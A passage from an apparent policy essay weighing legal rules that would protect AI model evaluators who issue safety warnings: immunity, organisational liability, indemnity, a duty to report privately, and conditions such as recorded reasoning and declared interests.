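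| Rule | Honest false alarm | Careless all-clear | Reckless accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Protects the evaluator | Protects the evaluator | Protects the evaluator |
| Liability only for markedly unreasonable conduct | Protects the evaluator | May protect the evaluator | No protection |
| Liability of the organisation only | Protects staff | Protects staff | Protects staff |
| Indemnity or insurance | Somebody else pays | Somebody else pays | Usually no cover |
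| Protection that depends on conditions | Protects the evaluator | No protection | No protection |

Full immunity is simple and inexpensive, and it would remove evaluators' fear of lawsuits. But it doesn't work in the other two cases, and people harmed because an evaluator carelessly declared a system safe would get no compensation.

The Japanese court that ruled on Mount Ontake used the test of markedly unreasonable conduct. That test suits scientific judgement, because competent evaluators can look at the same score and disagree about the probability of danger. But it is too lenient for public statements. The second evaluator could argue that 30 attempts were normal in the field, but nobody needs expert judgement to know that 30 failed attempts don't prove a model safe. Courts could apply the lenient test to the estimate and require ordinary care in what the evaluator tells the public about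 it. Italy's Supreme Court made much the same distinction after L'Aquila.

Making only the organisation liable would spare individuals what happened to the L'Aquila scientists, who faced prison for years, while still giving victims someone to sue. This is how it worked after the eruptions of Ontake, where families sued public bodies, and Whakaari, where GNS Science paid its own fine. The arrangement works well for a government institute, but a non-profit with ten staff might have to close after one judgment, and its staff would lose their jobs even though they weren't personally liable. Individuals should remain liable if they lie, since otherwise an employee could ruin a competitor's reputation at the employer's expense.

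An indemnity could solve that problem if the right body provided it. A developer that promised to pay an evaluator's legal costs would gain more leverage over the evaluator, and the promise would be useless if the developer itself sued. A government could offer the indemnity, and the European Commission could do so for its own panel at almost no cost. An advantage of insurance is that insurers can charge careless evaluators more, but evaluators may not be able to buy it after a dispute has begun. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that insurers turned the group down after OpenAI's subpoena. A fund that all large developers had to pay into, but none controlled, would be more dependable.

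Guaranteed access avoids the objection that immunity would protect careless or reckless evaluators, because an evaluator with a right to test can still lose a lawsuit. That right would have to include repeat tests, or a developer could give full access once and stop cooperating after a bad result.

Staying silent is the safest choice for an evaluator unless the law imposes a duty to warn. American doctors and teachers already have such a duty for suspected child abuse. They can be penalized for failing to report it, and the law protects them if an honest report turns out to be wrong. An evaluator could have a similar duty to tell a government body once the evidence passed a stated probability, such as the 10% at which a private notice became worthwhile in the biology example.

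The duty should require only private reports to a government office. If evaluators had to warn the public, they would issue warnings to protect themselves, and attackers would learn from some of those warnings which model to use. The duty also needs a threshold, because the office could be overwhelmed if every evaluator reported every doubtful result. The legal protection that comes with the duty would cover honest mistakes in the reports, while ordinary defamation law would still apply to public accusations.

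### Conditions for protection

A rule that protects evaluators only under certain conditions can treat the three invented cases differently, but the conditions must be clear enough for an evaluator to check whether it meets them before issuing a warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a safe harbour for auditors should require responsible disclosure and careful handling of sensitive information, and should not give blanket immunity. Those conditions concern how people test, and four others matter for a warning.

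To qualify for protection, an evaluator should have to record its reasoning before it issues a warning, including the result, the estimated probability and the main reasons for doubt. Lawyers might advise against keeping such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Making protection depend on the record would reverse that incentive, at least for evaluators.

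The evaluator should also declare its interests, such as fees from the developer, work for a rival or shares in either. The EU's panel members already publish such declarations. Anthropic's ban on fees that depend on results is useful but would not reveal that an evaluator gets half its income from one company. An evaluator that declares a conflict should keep its protection, because nearly every expert in the field has one.

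An evaluator that learns its warning was wrong should promptly send a correction to everyone who received the original. If it delays, it should lose protection only for harm that occurs after it learned of the mistake. If admitting an error also removed protection for the original warning, evaluators would have a reason not to admit errors.

The last condition is that protection should cover only claims the evidence supports. If a model failed all 30 attempts at a task, an evaluator would be protected if it said that the model's success rate is probably below 10%, but not if it said that the model is safe. Likewise, an evaluator would be protected if it reported that a model had passed a virology test that only 5% of harmless models pass, provided it had good grounds for the 5% figure. That protection would not cover an added claim that the developer had known and covered it up.

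The existing proposals differ on who should have to prove whether an evaluator met the conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* places the burden of proof on the people who want protection, whereas Longpre and Appel expect the developer not to act against them unless it has evidence that they broke the rules. An established auditor can easily produce its records, but a lone researcher may be unable to afford even the first stage of a lawsuit. As a compromise, evaluators could deposit a dated copy of their records with a government body or a university before they issue a warning. The developer would then have to show a court that the records were false or that the warning claimed more than they supported.
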